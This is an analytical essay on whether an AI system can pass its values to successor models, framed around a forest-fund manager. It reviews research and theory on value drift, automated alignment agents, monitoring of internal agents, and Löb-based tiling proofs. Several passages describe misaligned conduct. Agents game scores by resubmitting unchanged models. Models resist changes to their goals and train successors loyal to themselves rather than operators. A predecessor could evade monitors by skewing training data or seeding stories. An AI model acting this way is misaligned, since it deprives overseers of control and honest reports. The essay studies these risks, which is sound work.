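Successive commercial models offer a test of whether values stay the same in practice. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models. Each query combined a description of a situation, a survey item and a rating scale. The researchers converted the answers into scores on ten values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, tradition and stimulation, and compared the results with the answers of about 95,000 people.

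The profiles changed from one generation to the next in the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. The three values that stood out most in GPT-3.5 Turbo were stimulation, self-direction and hedonism, while in GPT-5 they were stimulation, hedonism and universalism. Training a model to follow instructions also changed its profile, in directions that differed between families. Zhang and colleagues describe the profiles as becoming more concentrated with each generation, but their figures for recent GPT models don't support this. GPT-5's answers had a spread of 0.150, compared with 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

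It is doubtful how far these scores capture the values that guide action. Zhang and colleagues looked for the easiest way to shift each value by a set amount. Changing the prompt was enough for six of the ten values in a small Llama model and seven in a Qwen model. If a prompt can move a score that far, the score is weak evidence of what the model would pursue in other circumstances. Models can also give the right answer and still act on the wrong goal, as many did when they took over a fund in the experiments by Menon and colleagues.

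A better test would compare what two generations do when an action has a cost. The forest fund could offer each the same choice between timber income and old trees, vary the amount of money, and record the price at which each agrees to sell. The survey has no such prices, so it can't rule out that a manager that rates tradition as very important might still sell the oldest part of the forest for a modest sum.

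The study can't show whether a developer tried to preserve a profile and failed or changed it on purpose. Similarity between generations would be equally hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues found that profiles varied much less between models from different companies than between people, so two generations could resemble each other because the whole industry trains models in similar ways. Gong and colleagues make the same point about faults, which can appear in several descendants of a model without being passed from one to another. The survey is evidence that a shared family name doesn't guarantee continuity, but it doesn't measure how well a deliberate transfer would work.

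### Training towards a stated target

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) noted in April that frontier models were already contributing to the development of their successors. In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can also train faults out of another model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and power seeking. For each fault, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. For up to two days, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received the model's scores on three to five tests of the fault.

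Each test score was the fraction of the possible improvement that the method achieved. Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* scores together and takes the *n*-th root. If a method scores 90% on two tests and zero on the third, the ordinary average is 60% but the geometric mean is zero, so an agent can't make up for neglecting one test by doing well on the others. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

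For all ten faults, the top-ranked method improved the results on a further test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues then selected also worked on larger models, up to 4.7 times the size. When the agents had only one test to optimise, the improvement didn't generalise. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while human researchers closed 20%. But the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, and the agents' figure was the best of many attempts.

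The part most relevant to succession is an early trial in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The unfinished version had already received some training relevant to alignment, so the 2,400 examples don't account for all of the 65%.

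This is good evidence that one model can move another towards a target that people have defined and can measure, but much weaker evidence that a manager can pass on its own values. In the main experiments, the rules barred the agents from training the model on the agents' own answers, and most of the successful methods used the model's own output instead. The targets came from the tests. A manager with none of the ten faults could be honest and modest about what it knows but still not care about trees at all.

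Anthropic first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title is more accurate. A forest owner could define a test for "never deceives the villagers" more easily than one for "weighs the old oaks against the stream as I would". *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the risk with targets like the second. If neither people nor agents can judge the work well, both may overlook the same systematic errors, and the developer may hand over to a badly trained successor while fully confident that it has the right values.

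Chen and colleagues also confirmed that the agents had cheated on 39 of 1,601 methods, usually by resubmitting an unchanged model to try for a luckier score. None of these became a reported result. But a predecessor trying to get its successor through a test, whatever the successor's values, could use the same tricks and would have a stronger reason to hide them.

### A successor that agrees 99% of the time

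Suppose that training succeeds by the usual standard, and the new manager agrees with the old one on 990 of the owner's 1,000 test cases. Of the 1,000, 980 are routine matters such as firewood permits and 20 concern the sale or flooding of land. A wrong routine decision costs 1,000 and a wrong one about land costs 10 million.

If the ten disagreements fell at random, about 9.8 would be routine and 0.2 would concern land, for an expected cost of about 2 million. If all ten concerned land, the cost would be 100 million. The successor would agree with its predecessor on 99% of cases either way, but if all ten disagreements concerned land, it would get half the land decisions wrong.

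There are good reasons to expect the second situation. Repeated copying loses rare things first, and the old manager may have made very few decisions about land for a student to learn from. Distillation adds to the problem because it usually reduces the gap between student and teacher averaged over all cases. Suppose that one training case in a thousand concerns land, and that the teacher refuses to sell 99.9% of the time while the student refuses half the time. By the Kullback–Leibler measure, this adds about 0.0007 to the average gap. If the teacher also grants 97% of routine firewood permits and the student 95%, that harmless difference adds about 0.005. Correcting the permits would therefore reduce the average gap about seven times as much as correcting the land decisions.

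The 99% figure describes cases drawn from the owner's test, but an opponent such as the water company doesn't pick its offers at random. It can keep rewording a proposal until it finds a version the new manager accepts and the old one would have refused.

Before training begins, the owner can have copies of the old manager answer questions about a thousand imaginary land deals, so that the student gets as many examples of land as of firewood. The owner can also score the two kinds of decision separately and combine the scores with a geometric mean, as Chen and colleagues did with their tests, which lowers the successor's score from 99% to 71%. Both methods work only for kinds of decision that the owner has thought of. Even developers who look hard for dangerous behaviour can miss it. In its assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its audits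 before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

### What "exactly" could mean

When the old manager and its successor have different designs, Christiano's "exactly" can mean at most that they make identical decisions over a stated range of cases. None of the experiments comes near that. The best of them reduce known faults or transfer a simple preference, and their results are averages, which would allow a successor to be wrong about every piece of land.

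An owner may also be able to preserve the old manager's values exactly by keeping the old manager, since it can be copied perfectly. The fund could let the new manager handle ordinary business but require the consent of a fresh copy of the old one for any decision about land. In the example, the old manager would decide all 20 land cases, and the new one agreed with it on the other 980. The new manager would then need only enough of the old values to recognise when to ask. That is easier, but not trivial, because if the water company offered a 99-year lease instead of a purchase, the new manager might not recognise it as a decision about land. The old manager might also not understand a contract that depends on technology developed since its training.

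Without such an arrangement, the number of approximate transfers matters a great deal, and so does what each successor learns from. Suppose that every decision is a yes or a no and that each handover independently reverses a proportion *d* of them. After *n* handovers, the proportion that still agree with the original manager is

$$\frac{1+(1-2d)^n}{2}.$$

If *d* is 1%, agreement is 97% after three handovers and 57% after a hundred, which is little better than chance. For difficult decisions with a *d* of 10%, agreement falls to 76% after three handovers. If every successor learns directly from the original manager's stored copy instead of from its immediate predecessor, agreement stays at 99% when *d* is 1% and 90% when *d* is 10%, however many handovers there are. Keeping the original available therefore does more to preserve agreement than a modest improvement in the training method.

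An owner who can tolerate some loss may accept a few approximate transfers. If *f*, the chance that each handover succeeds, is 0.9, the chance that five handovers all succeed is 59%. An owner who wants that chance to be 90% needs an *f* of about 0.98. No experiment so far supports either value of *f* for a real manager.

Making few transfers also doesn't limit how long an error lasts. Once technology is stable and the manager is copied exactly, the fund keeps whatever faults the last new design had. Suppose this manager is right about almost everything but wrongly approves the sale of one parcel of forest every fifty years. An owner who planned to replace it after a decade would probably never notice. But if the forest has twenty parcels and perfect copies of the manager remain in charge, the last parcel will be sold after a thousand years.

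## Whose values an AI passes on when it builds its successor

Whoever controls the training of a new design can use the same methods to give it the old values. Christiano wrote that a machine's owners or its predecessors could determine its values, and it doesn't matter which of them does as long as both want the same things. Once the predecessor's values have drifted, a better training method only helps it pass on the wrong values more accurately.

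The forest manager that came to care as much about jobs as about trees now counts a job as worth a whole hectare of forest, while its owner counts it as worth a fifth of a hectare. A successor with the owner's weighting would save 900 hectares and 50 jobs, and one with the manager's weighting would save 700 hectares and 300 jobs. The first scores 910 and the second 760 under the owner's weighting. They score 950 and 1,000 under the manager's, so a manager that follows its own values builds the second. An owner therefore has to measure handover fidelity against his own values, because a successor that perfectly copies its predecessor may not share them.

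How much harm this does depends on how a drifted manager builds. Suppose each manager has a 10% chance of drifting during its term, and one that hasn't drifted always builds a faithful successor. Let *r* be the probability that a drifted manager follows the owner's record anyway. In the long run, a new manager starts out with the owner's values with a probability of

$$\frac{r}{1-0.9\,(1-r)}.$$

If *r* is zero, the probability falls to 35% after ten handovers and keeps falling. It settles at 53% if *r* is 10%, and at 91% if *r* is 50%. A line of managers can withstand much drift if the managers that have drifted still build what the owner asked for.

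### How much of the building AI already does

People at AI companies still decide what a new model should value, but AI systems do a growing share of the development work. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that, according to Anthropic in September 2026, its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The company rated its work on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work had reached at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached AL5.

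These figures are rough. The index is a prototype that Anthropic built from Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean a proportional gain in speed. In an August report described in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. The 26% covers many kinds of research and engineering, so it doesn't measure Claude's influence on a new model's values.

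Supervision at AL4 is limited by the supervisor's attention. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Raj adds that about 30,000 AI agents were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and a second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a person. These checks may catch an agent that breaks into a server, but it's less clear that they would catch one that repeatedly chose training examples slightly different from those its employer would have chosen.

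### Why a manager would guard its goals

The usual reason to expect such behaviour comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain tendencies, including protecting their own goals, "unless explicitly counteracted". Tomasik quotes his example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist wants to alter so that it enjoys burning books. Once altered, it would destroy the books it now wants to save, so it has a strong reason to stop the arsonist.

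The reasoning works because the agent judges the change by the goal it has now. Let *U* be the number of books saved and *V* any other goal. Then

$$E[U \mid \text{later choices maximise } U] \;\ge\; E[U \mid \text{later choices maximise } V],$$

since no way of choosing saves more books, on average, than choosing so as to save the most books. If the agent expects to save 5,000 books with its present goal and none as a book burner, it should be willing to sacrifice up to 50 books to remove a 1% risk of the arsonist succeeding.

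The inequality holds no matter who makes the later choices. An agent that wants books to survive, whoever saves them, should therefore want its successor to have the goal *U* too. This is good for an owner if the manager has the right values and bad if the manager has drifted. The owner can't count on a drifted manager to correct itself when it becomes clever enough to notice the drift, because by its present values there is nothing to correct. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, says of AIs in general that they may well prefer to change themselves, but not necessarily in ways people would like.

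The argument assumes that the agent has a consistent goal. In Self-Aware Systems' *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro supported this assumption with a theorem much like Savage's, but real systems don't necessarily meet the theorem's conditions. The agent also has to foresee how new goals would change its behaviour and be able to prevent that change. Several of the models that managed simulated funds lost their original goal after a few quarters of trading, even though nobody had tampered with it.

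Even an agent that meets all these conditions may have reason to change the values it passes on. Omohundro wrote that "almost all" systems would protect their utility functions, and allowed for exceptions. According to Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), others can get a system to change its goals by convincing it that refusing would probably serve its current goals worse. For example, if the water company could inspect the manager's program, it might promise to leave the valley alone only if the next manager gave some weight to the town's water supply. A manager that cared only about trees might then save the most trees by building a successor that also cared about the water supply.

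Agent-relative goals are another exception, since an agent that only wants to read the books itself gains nothing from a successor that loves reading. For an owner, the most useful exception is a manager whose goal is to do what its owner wants. It doesn't object when the owner replaces oaks with pines or asks for a successor with different priorities. It still protects its obedience and builds it into its successor, as the owner would hope. But much depends on whom the manager takes to be the owner. If training has taught it to please whoever signs its instructions, it will protect that goal just as firmly, and the landowner's nephew could take control by obtaining the signature. After the landowner dies, the manager can obey him only by following its own interpretation of the deed.

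### A manager that declines to build

If an AI manager tries to preserve its goals but can't control what a successor's goals would be, it may be better off not building one. Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that this problem would stop many AIs from improving themselves, for the same reason that people worry about AIs more capable than humans. He expects AIs to act as if they had such fears, without claiming that they really do.

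A builder might try to give its successor the formula used to score it during training. If that formula rewards each system only for what that system produces, the successor will be a rival, like the two copies of the forest manager that each lobbied to get the other's budget. Salib expects goals of this kind to be the default, because a system would learn very little from being rewarded for others' work.

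Sharing one formula between both systems doesn't solve the problem, because a system can learn a different goal from the one the formula rewards. Salib describes an AI that learned to open chests with keys in a training environment that always had more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good policy. When researchers moved the AI to an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. If such an AI now valued keys, a successor that learned to value only chests would not share its values. The first AI could easily copy the formula, but its own values would be spread across billions of parameters that it couldn't interpret any better than people can. Salib therefore thinks an AI would find it roughly as hard as people do to ensure that a successor has the intended values.

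He concludes that much depends on the order in which an AI becomes able to build a better AI, to recognise the danger in doing so, and to control the new AI's goals. He thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three and controlling the new AI's goals is the hardest. An AI of roughly human ability would then see the danger before it could remove it, and progress would stall for a while, "at least if AIs have their way".

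An AI could still improve itself more safely by making exact copies or moving to faster hardware, since neither changes its parameters. Salib warns that a large group of copies may behave differently from a single copy, and that a mind running at a very different speed may develop new priorities. But both are much less risky than training a new design.

A manager also has to weigh the risk of building a successor against the gain. If the forest's manager would save 300 hectares by staying in office, and a successor would save 900 with the same values but none with different ones, the manager should build the successor whenever it thinks the chance of passing on its values is above a third. Competition lowers that threshold. If the water company has already upgraded and the old manager would now save only 90 hectares, the threshold falls to 10%. Tomasik likewise notes that competing AIs may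 face pressure to improve quickly even if their goals become less secure. Salib answers that AIs could coordinate to avoid such a race more easily than people can, but this is little help if the people who run the water company decide when to upgrade.

A commenter under the LessWrong post *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively …* makes the related objection that once AIs can do the work of self-improvement, their makers will have them do it. Anthropic's figures fit this objection better than Salib's prediction. They aren't a fair test of his prediction, though, since current models may lack the stable goals his argument requires.

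Even if Salib is right, the owner gains only a delay. The manager refuses to build a successor only until it learns how to secure its own values in one. If those values have drifted by then, it would pass on the drifted values. A crude goal may also be easier to secure than a complicated one, so a manager that cares only about the number of hectares under trees might be willing to build a successor long before a manager that understands why the owner loved the old oaks.

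### What models choose for a successor

The most direct experiment on this question comes from *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026), which tested whether a model's idea of what "I" refers to affects what it does with a successor. Hao and Ho used five models with public parameters, one each from the gpt-oss, Muse, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma families. They trained one version of each model to identify as its parameters, and four others to identify as the running process, the model family, the goal and the preferences. Each version was trained on 1,200 questions and answers that said only what the model was and when it would cease to exist. Another AI checked that the answers expressed no wishes, intentions or value judgements.

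The training changed what the models protected. In one test, a maintainer proposed ending one feature of the model's deployment, such as its parameters or its goal, and let the model decide. Each trained version was 8 to 52 percentage points more likely than the untrained model to reject the loss of the feature it identified with, and was often more willing to give up the others.

For the main successor question, Hao and Ho told each model that it had built a more capable model of the same series at the operator's request. It would retire once the new model was running, though a backup of it would remain. The new model had no goal, preferences or idea of itself yet. The old model could train it to see itself as the old model's continuation, as a separate individual that put the old model's instructions above the operator's, or as a separate individual that followed the operator. Hao and Ho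 collected 192 answers from each version of each model, compared with 64 per case in most of the earlier tests. The table gives average percentages over the five models.

| What the model took itself to be | Continuation of the old model | Old model's instructions first | Operator's instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Parameters | 11 | 4 | 85 |
| Running process | 10 | 4 | 86 |
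| Model family | 48 | 8 | 43 |
| Goal | 44 | 10 | 46 |
| Preferences | 43 | 17 | 41 |

The extra training alone can't explain the result, because the versions that identified with their parameters or running process had just as much of it and stayed fairly close to the untrained models. The difference is that a newly trained successor can't have the old model's parameters or process, but it can share its family, goal or preferences.

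Hao and Ho overstate the case when they describe the continuation answers as going against the operator's instruction. The operator in the prompt had asked for a successor but did not say how to configure it or whom it should obey. A successor that sees itself as the old model's continuation could still follow the operator. Only the middle option clearly puts the old model above the operator, and no version chose it in more than 17% of answers on average. Even that rate would be alarming in a real line of managers, since at 17% per handover the chance of at least one such choice exceeds one half by the fourth handover.

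In another scenario, the models could adjust the successor's training material, which had six groups of texts with different accounts of identity. The trained versions raised the share of their own account in 67% to 88% of answers. Even the version that identified with its running process did so in 69% of answers, although no successor could be that process. These models may simply have preferred the account they had learned was true.

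A third scenario separated passing on a belief about identity from passing on the features a model identifies with. The model had no backup and could give its successor its own family, goal or preferences, or different ones, with or without matching lessons about identity. The versions trained to identify with these features passed on their own in 94% to 98% of answers. They almost never chose to teach their idea of identity to a successor with a different goal, which Hao and Ho take as evidence that the models want to continue themselves.

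Most of the effect looks like a general tendency to favor continuity, with a smaller part that concerns the model itself. In the paper's appendix, three of the five models answered the same question about a successor to an unrelated system. On average, they kept that system's goal in 93% of answers, compared with 97% for their own. They kept its preferences in 87%, compared with 94% for their own, and its model family in 80%, compared with 93%.

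The wording of the choice matters at least as much. Untrained models left the successor to the operator in 96% of answers to the main question, but in the third scenario they gave it their own preferences in 98%. They had also rejected proposals to replace their own preferences in at least 92% of their decisions. They look obedient in the first case and like Omohundro's book lover in the other two, but neither impression is reliable. A model that refuses an unexplained change with no stated benefit may only be cautious, and none of these scenarios let it choose to ask the operator what he wanted. The averages also don't show refusals to answer. The untrained gpt-oss made a choice in only 58% of its answers to the main question.

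Each scenario was also a single hypothetical question, and the models had no tools and no successor to build. Hao and Ho trained each version only once and didn't test whether its new self-image would survive further training. A model that learns from 1,200 short dialogues that it *is* its goal may differ from one that reaches that view by working for years. But they point out that the published guidelines of OpenAI and Anthropic don't settle what a model's "I" refers to, so a commercial model might accidentally pick up any of the ideas they installed.

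### What a builder has read about AI

Stories and articles about AI are one possible source of such habits. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied the amount of training text about AI behaving well or badly. They then gave each model thousands of questions, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable action. One question came from a passage in *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form, in which an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself. The model had to choose between building a successor that accepts its developers' goals and one that serves the old model's values while appearing to serve the developers'.

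On questions like this one, a model trained on ordinary web text chose the unacceptable action 45% of the time. When the researchers removed most writing about AI, the rate fell to 31%. When they instead added documents about AIs behaving badly, amounting to about 1% of the training text, the rate was 51%. With a similar amount about AIs behaving well, it was 9%. The added documents described situations close to the test questions, which could have made the test too easy. But on other questions, which Tice and colleagues had not written documents for, the good examples still reduced the rate from 40% to 6%, while the bad examples made no difference.

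The benefit survived the later training that turns a model into an assistant. With one set of instructions, the ordinary model chose badly in 34% of cases and the model trained on good examples in 9%. Even the model trained on extra stories of bad behaviour ended up better than the ordinary one, perhaps because having many examples of a fault made it easier for later training to correct.

These rates cover deception, power seeking and much else, so they don't measure how the models would treat a successor. The models were small, and the test recorded which of two actions they picked. Still, the result matters for a line of managers, because a predecessor may write some of the text its successor learns from. The forest's manager could fill 1% of that text with stories about loyal forest managers or about managers who knew better than their owners. By doing so, the manager might influence how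 its successor builds the next manager, even if both of them run the forest the same way.

### Judging a manager as a builder

A manager's good performance in office is weak evidence of how it will build its successor. Thirty years of sensible decisions about firewood don't show what the manager will do when its values and the owner's call for different successors. The owner needs to know *r*, the chance that a manager whose values have drifted still follows the record, and none of these experiments measured it. Chen and colleagues had AI agents train other models towards targets that people had chosen, but didn't give the agents values that conflicted with those targets.

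An owner could create the conflict on purpose by training some copies of the manager to care as much about jobs as about trees, then asking each to build a small successor from the deed. If 60 out of 60 built what the deed required, he could be 95% confident that *r* was at least 95% under those conditions. The result might not carry over to a real handover. Values that the owner installed last week may influence a manager less than values it acquired over thirty years, and a copy that recognised the test might behave better than it otherwise would. He should also vary the wording of the request, because the untrained models behaved so differently from one question to the next.

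An operator can avoid one danger by stating exactly which values the successor should have. In all of Hao and Ho's successor scenarios, the operator left the choice to the model. A clear instruction might have changed the answers, though their experiment can't show by how much.

The owner can also rely less on *r* by giving the work to a builder that has had little time to drift. A freshly reset copy of the manager could build the successor from the deed, while the experienced manager supplied facts about leases and beetles but had no control over the training. If this reduced the chance of a drifted builder from 10% to 1%, the values would have a 90% chance of surviving ten handovers even if *r* were zero. Using a reset copy would not correct a fault the manager had from the start, because the copy would have it too.

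## Checking a successor before it takes over

Somebody has to approve the new manager before it takes control, whoever builds it. This is harder than checking a copy, because the new manager is usually brought in for being better at the job. Suppose it wants to give up forty hectares of healthy oak for a strip of bog beside the water company's road. The old manager can't tell whether the trade would stop the dam or whether the new manager just cares less about oaks. If the old manager could work out the best decision in every such case, the fund wouldn't need to replace it.

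*Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that nobody could predict in detail what a much cleverer mind would do. The approver therefore has to rely on more general facts. A beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves, but can predict that the grandmaster will win, because the beginner knows that the grandmaster wants to win and plays well. The approver can easily establish how capable a new manager is, but can't easily establish what it wants.

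Keeping the old manager doesn't entirely avoid the problem. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, its future self is just another part of the environment. A manager that studies contract law for thirty years may end up as far beyond its younger self as a new design would be.

### Why a proof system can't vouch for itself

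The most demanding form of approval is a mathematical proof that the successor is safe. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) looked for agents that would approve building agents very like themselves, with similar goals. They called these tiling agents because the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. Christiano helped refine the work at a workshop in November 2012, eighteen months before he suggested that managers might persist indefinitely.

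Suppose the old manager acts only if it can prove, using a fixed set of axioms and rules *T*, that the action is safe for the forest. The new manager follows the same rule with the same *T*, but it is faster and finds proofs that the old one would never have found. It looks like an ideal successor, and the old manager might try to approve it with this argument:

1. The new manager will take an action only if *T* proves that the action is safe.
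2. Whatever *T* proves is true.
3. So whatever the new manager does will be safe.

The old manager can't prove the second step. Write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, states that

$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box P \rightarrow P), \text{ then } T \vdash P.$$

In words, *T* can prove "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true" only when it can prove *P* itself. Let *P* be "flooding the valley is safe for the forest". To approve the new manager without knowing what it will do, the old one must prove that *if* *T* proves flooding safe, then flooding is safe. By Löb's theorem, a *T* that could prove this conditional would also prove that flooding is safe. A proof system that could prove such a conditional for every action would therefore approve every action, including felling every tree, so a sound system has to leave the second step unproved. The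 old manager must then reject a successor that reasons exactly as it does, even its own copy.

The proof of the theorem uses a sentence *L* that refers to itself. *T* can prove that *L* is equivalent to "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".

1. Suppose that *T* proves *L*. Then *T* also proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*", because that is what *L* amounts to.
2. *T* can check its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves *L*. Putting the two together, it proves *P*.
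3. *T* can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if *T* proves *L*, then *T* proves *P*".
4. By assumption, *T* proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P*". Combining this with the previous line gives "if *T* proves *L*, then *P*".
5. But that is *L*. So *T* has proved *L*, and by the second line it proves *P*.

Little of this depends on arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they contain self-referring sentences like *L*. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy use one of these logics. The paper offers two replacements that avoid the contradiction and still give a defensible account of human-like knowledge and belief. A manager using one of them would still need a way to decide which successors to accept.

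### Trust that runs downhill

A manager can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system than its own. For example, *T*₁ could be a proof system *T*₀ plus the axiom "whatever *T*₀ proves is true", *T*₂ could be *T*₁ plus the same axiom about *T*₁, and so on. A manager that uses *T*₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉₉, which can approve one that uses *T*₉₈. The hundredth successor uses *T*₀ and can't approve a successor this way. Each new manager may be faster than the last and know more about forests, but it can prove less. An owner who expects a thousand handovers could start with *T*₁₀₀₀, but any starting number allows only finitely many handovers, so this method can't let a manager persist indefinitely.

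Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found partial ways round this. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), a response to their work, describes their two constructions of an infinite line of agents, in which each agent can prove that it is justified in activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. It also suggests letting the second agent think but not act. In the simplest version, the new manager would send the old one a complete proof that swapping the oaks for the bog is safe, and the old manager would check it line by line and make the swap itself. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the old manager can check the proof and needn't assume that whatever is provable is true. Checking a proof is also far easier than finding one. The drawbacks are that the old manager can never retire and the new one can do only what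 somebody can prove safe.

*Working through a small tiling result* (2025) reduces the problem to a toy case. Somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, whose code it can read, as its successor. The designer wants every program in every chain of successors to accept the chocolate. The obvious design accepts a successor if it can prove that every program in every chain starting with that successor accepts chocolate. Löb's theorem implies that a program with this design can't accept itself as a successor.

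The remedy is to redefine a good program as one that takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that are *provably* good in the same sense. The program can easily show that it meets this definition, because it never accepts a successor without a proof. It accepts itself and the original design. However, it rejects a program that looks for a proof that a proof exists, although such a program seems just as safe. The post calls the method "quite brittle" and notes that someone had proposed the idea thirteen years earlier.

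The new definition also requires the designer to trust the proof system. The program has shown that every future successor will come with a proof, but not that the proofs will be right. The designer can conclude that the chocolate is safe only by assuming, from outside the system, that what it proves is true. Mathematicians routinely make a similar assumption when they trust axioms they can't prove consistent.

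### Replacing certainty with probability

Löb's theorem concerns proof, but most managers would accept being nearly sure. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem fails for agents that reason with probabilities. In the same year, Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Barasz proposed a way for a system to assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. Although no computer could run their method, it avoids contradiction because the system has access to its own probabilities to any desired precision but never exactly.

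*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, describes an algorithm, called a logical inductor, that a computer could run in principle. It assigns probabilities to mathematical claims before it has had time to prove or refute them, and improves those probabilities as it thinks. The usual standard of rationality is that no bookmaker should be able to offer a set of bets that the reasoner accepts and is certain to lose on. That is too strict for a reasoner that hasn't yet worked out everything its beliefs imply, so the paper uses a weaker standard, that no bookmaker can do this with a limited amount of computation.

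Logical inductors come to trust their later selves. Let *P*ₙ(*X*) be the probability that the inductor gives to the claim *X* on day *n*, and let *m* be some later day. As *n* grows,

$$P_n\big(X \mid P_m(X) \approx p\big) \approx p.$$

If the inductor learns that its later self will give *X* a probability of 90%, it raises or lowers its own probability to about 90%, even without knowing the later self's reasons. An old manager would need roughly this attitude to accept swapping oaks for bog.

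The guarantee holds only in the long run. Early beliefs can be almost anything, and *Working through a small tiling result* notes that the total distortion is only known to be finite. A finite number of mistakes may still include selling the valley. This kind of self-trust also covers only beliefs, not values, so the later self may correctly predict how many trees a deal would save but no longer care about saving them.

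*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) deals with decisions rather than beliefs. In the paper, one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The paper considers agents that follow updateless decision theory, which means they choose whatever they would have wanted to commit to in advance. It proves that if such an agent picks its responses to all possible situations at once, it has nothing to gain from changing itself, provided that its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. This is because the agent could get the same results by choosing the right responses in the first place as it could by rewriting itself.

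But an agent that has settled every response in advance isn't trusting anybody. A more realistic agent decides each case as it comes up, and may then fail to cooperate with itself. In one example, somebody asks the agent twice to press a red or a green button and erases its memory in between. The agent gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for one of each. If it thinks its other choice is red with probability *q*, it expects $5*q* from pressing red and $10(1 − *q*) from pressing green. It will therefore press red whenever *q* is above two thirds, although pressing green both times would earn more. An agent that knew this about itself would have a reason to modify its later choices.

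Demski and colleagues prove that the case-by-case agent won't prefer to modify itself if it faces no such coordination problems and meets several other conditions. The agent must know how it will decide later and how good its choice will be, but it needn't know what it will choose. They compare this to knowing the quality of your next chess move before you know the move, and admit that assuming the agent knows this comes close to assuming away the problem. The proof also requires that each modification change only one response and trigger no further modifications.

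They expect that later theorems can relax this last limit but not remove it. An agent that learns from experience, including a manager meant to last indefinitely, can't learn whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences.

An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent misjudge the value of its later choice by some amount ε. It argues that this error passes into the final result without growing, and that the average error shrinks to zero as the agent learns. Even if this is right, it may not be enough. If the risks of failure at successive handovers are 10%, 5%, 3.3% and so on, their average also shrinks to zero, but the chain is certain to break eventually. The comparison is loose because the follow-up deals with errors of valuation, not chances of failure, but an owner would want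 to know the total error as well as the average.

None of these theorems shows whether the manager's values are right. A manager that has come to prefer jobs to trees would satisfy them just as well, and would approve successors with the same preference. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and think tiling theorems are a long way from giving significant practical advice.

### The case for proof

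Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted proof anyway because each change has its own chance of failing, and those risks accumulate. Tomasik quotes him as arguing that an AI that doesn't prove its changes correct is "guaranteed to go wrong in a billion sequential self-modifications". If each change has a one in a million chance of failing, the formula *f*ⁿ gives a 37% probability that a million changes all succeed, and about one in 10⁴³⁴ that a billion do. To have a 99% chance of getting through a billion, the system would need a failure rate of about one in a hundred billion per change. Nobody could establish a rate that low by testing, whereas a proof covers every case. Yudkowsky claimed only that proof leaves a chance of success if everything else goes right, not that it removes all risk.

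The risk depends heavily on the number of changes. A system that keeps editing its own code could plausibly make a billion, but a manager that the fund replaces once a year goes through only a thousand in a thousand years. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, the manager has a 99.9% chance of surviving them all. An agent that can't reach the confidence it needs can also make fewer changes.

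Tomasik objects that proof looks extremely difficult for the systems people build, which learn from data and can't be fully interpreted by anyone. He and Mark Waser, whom Yudkowsky was answering, both suspect that there may be a basic trade-off between how easily people can prove things about a system and how freely it can learn.

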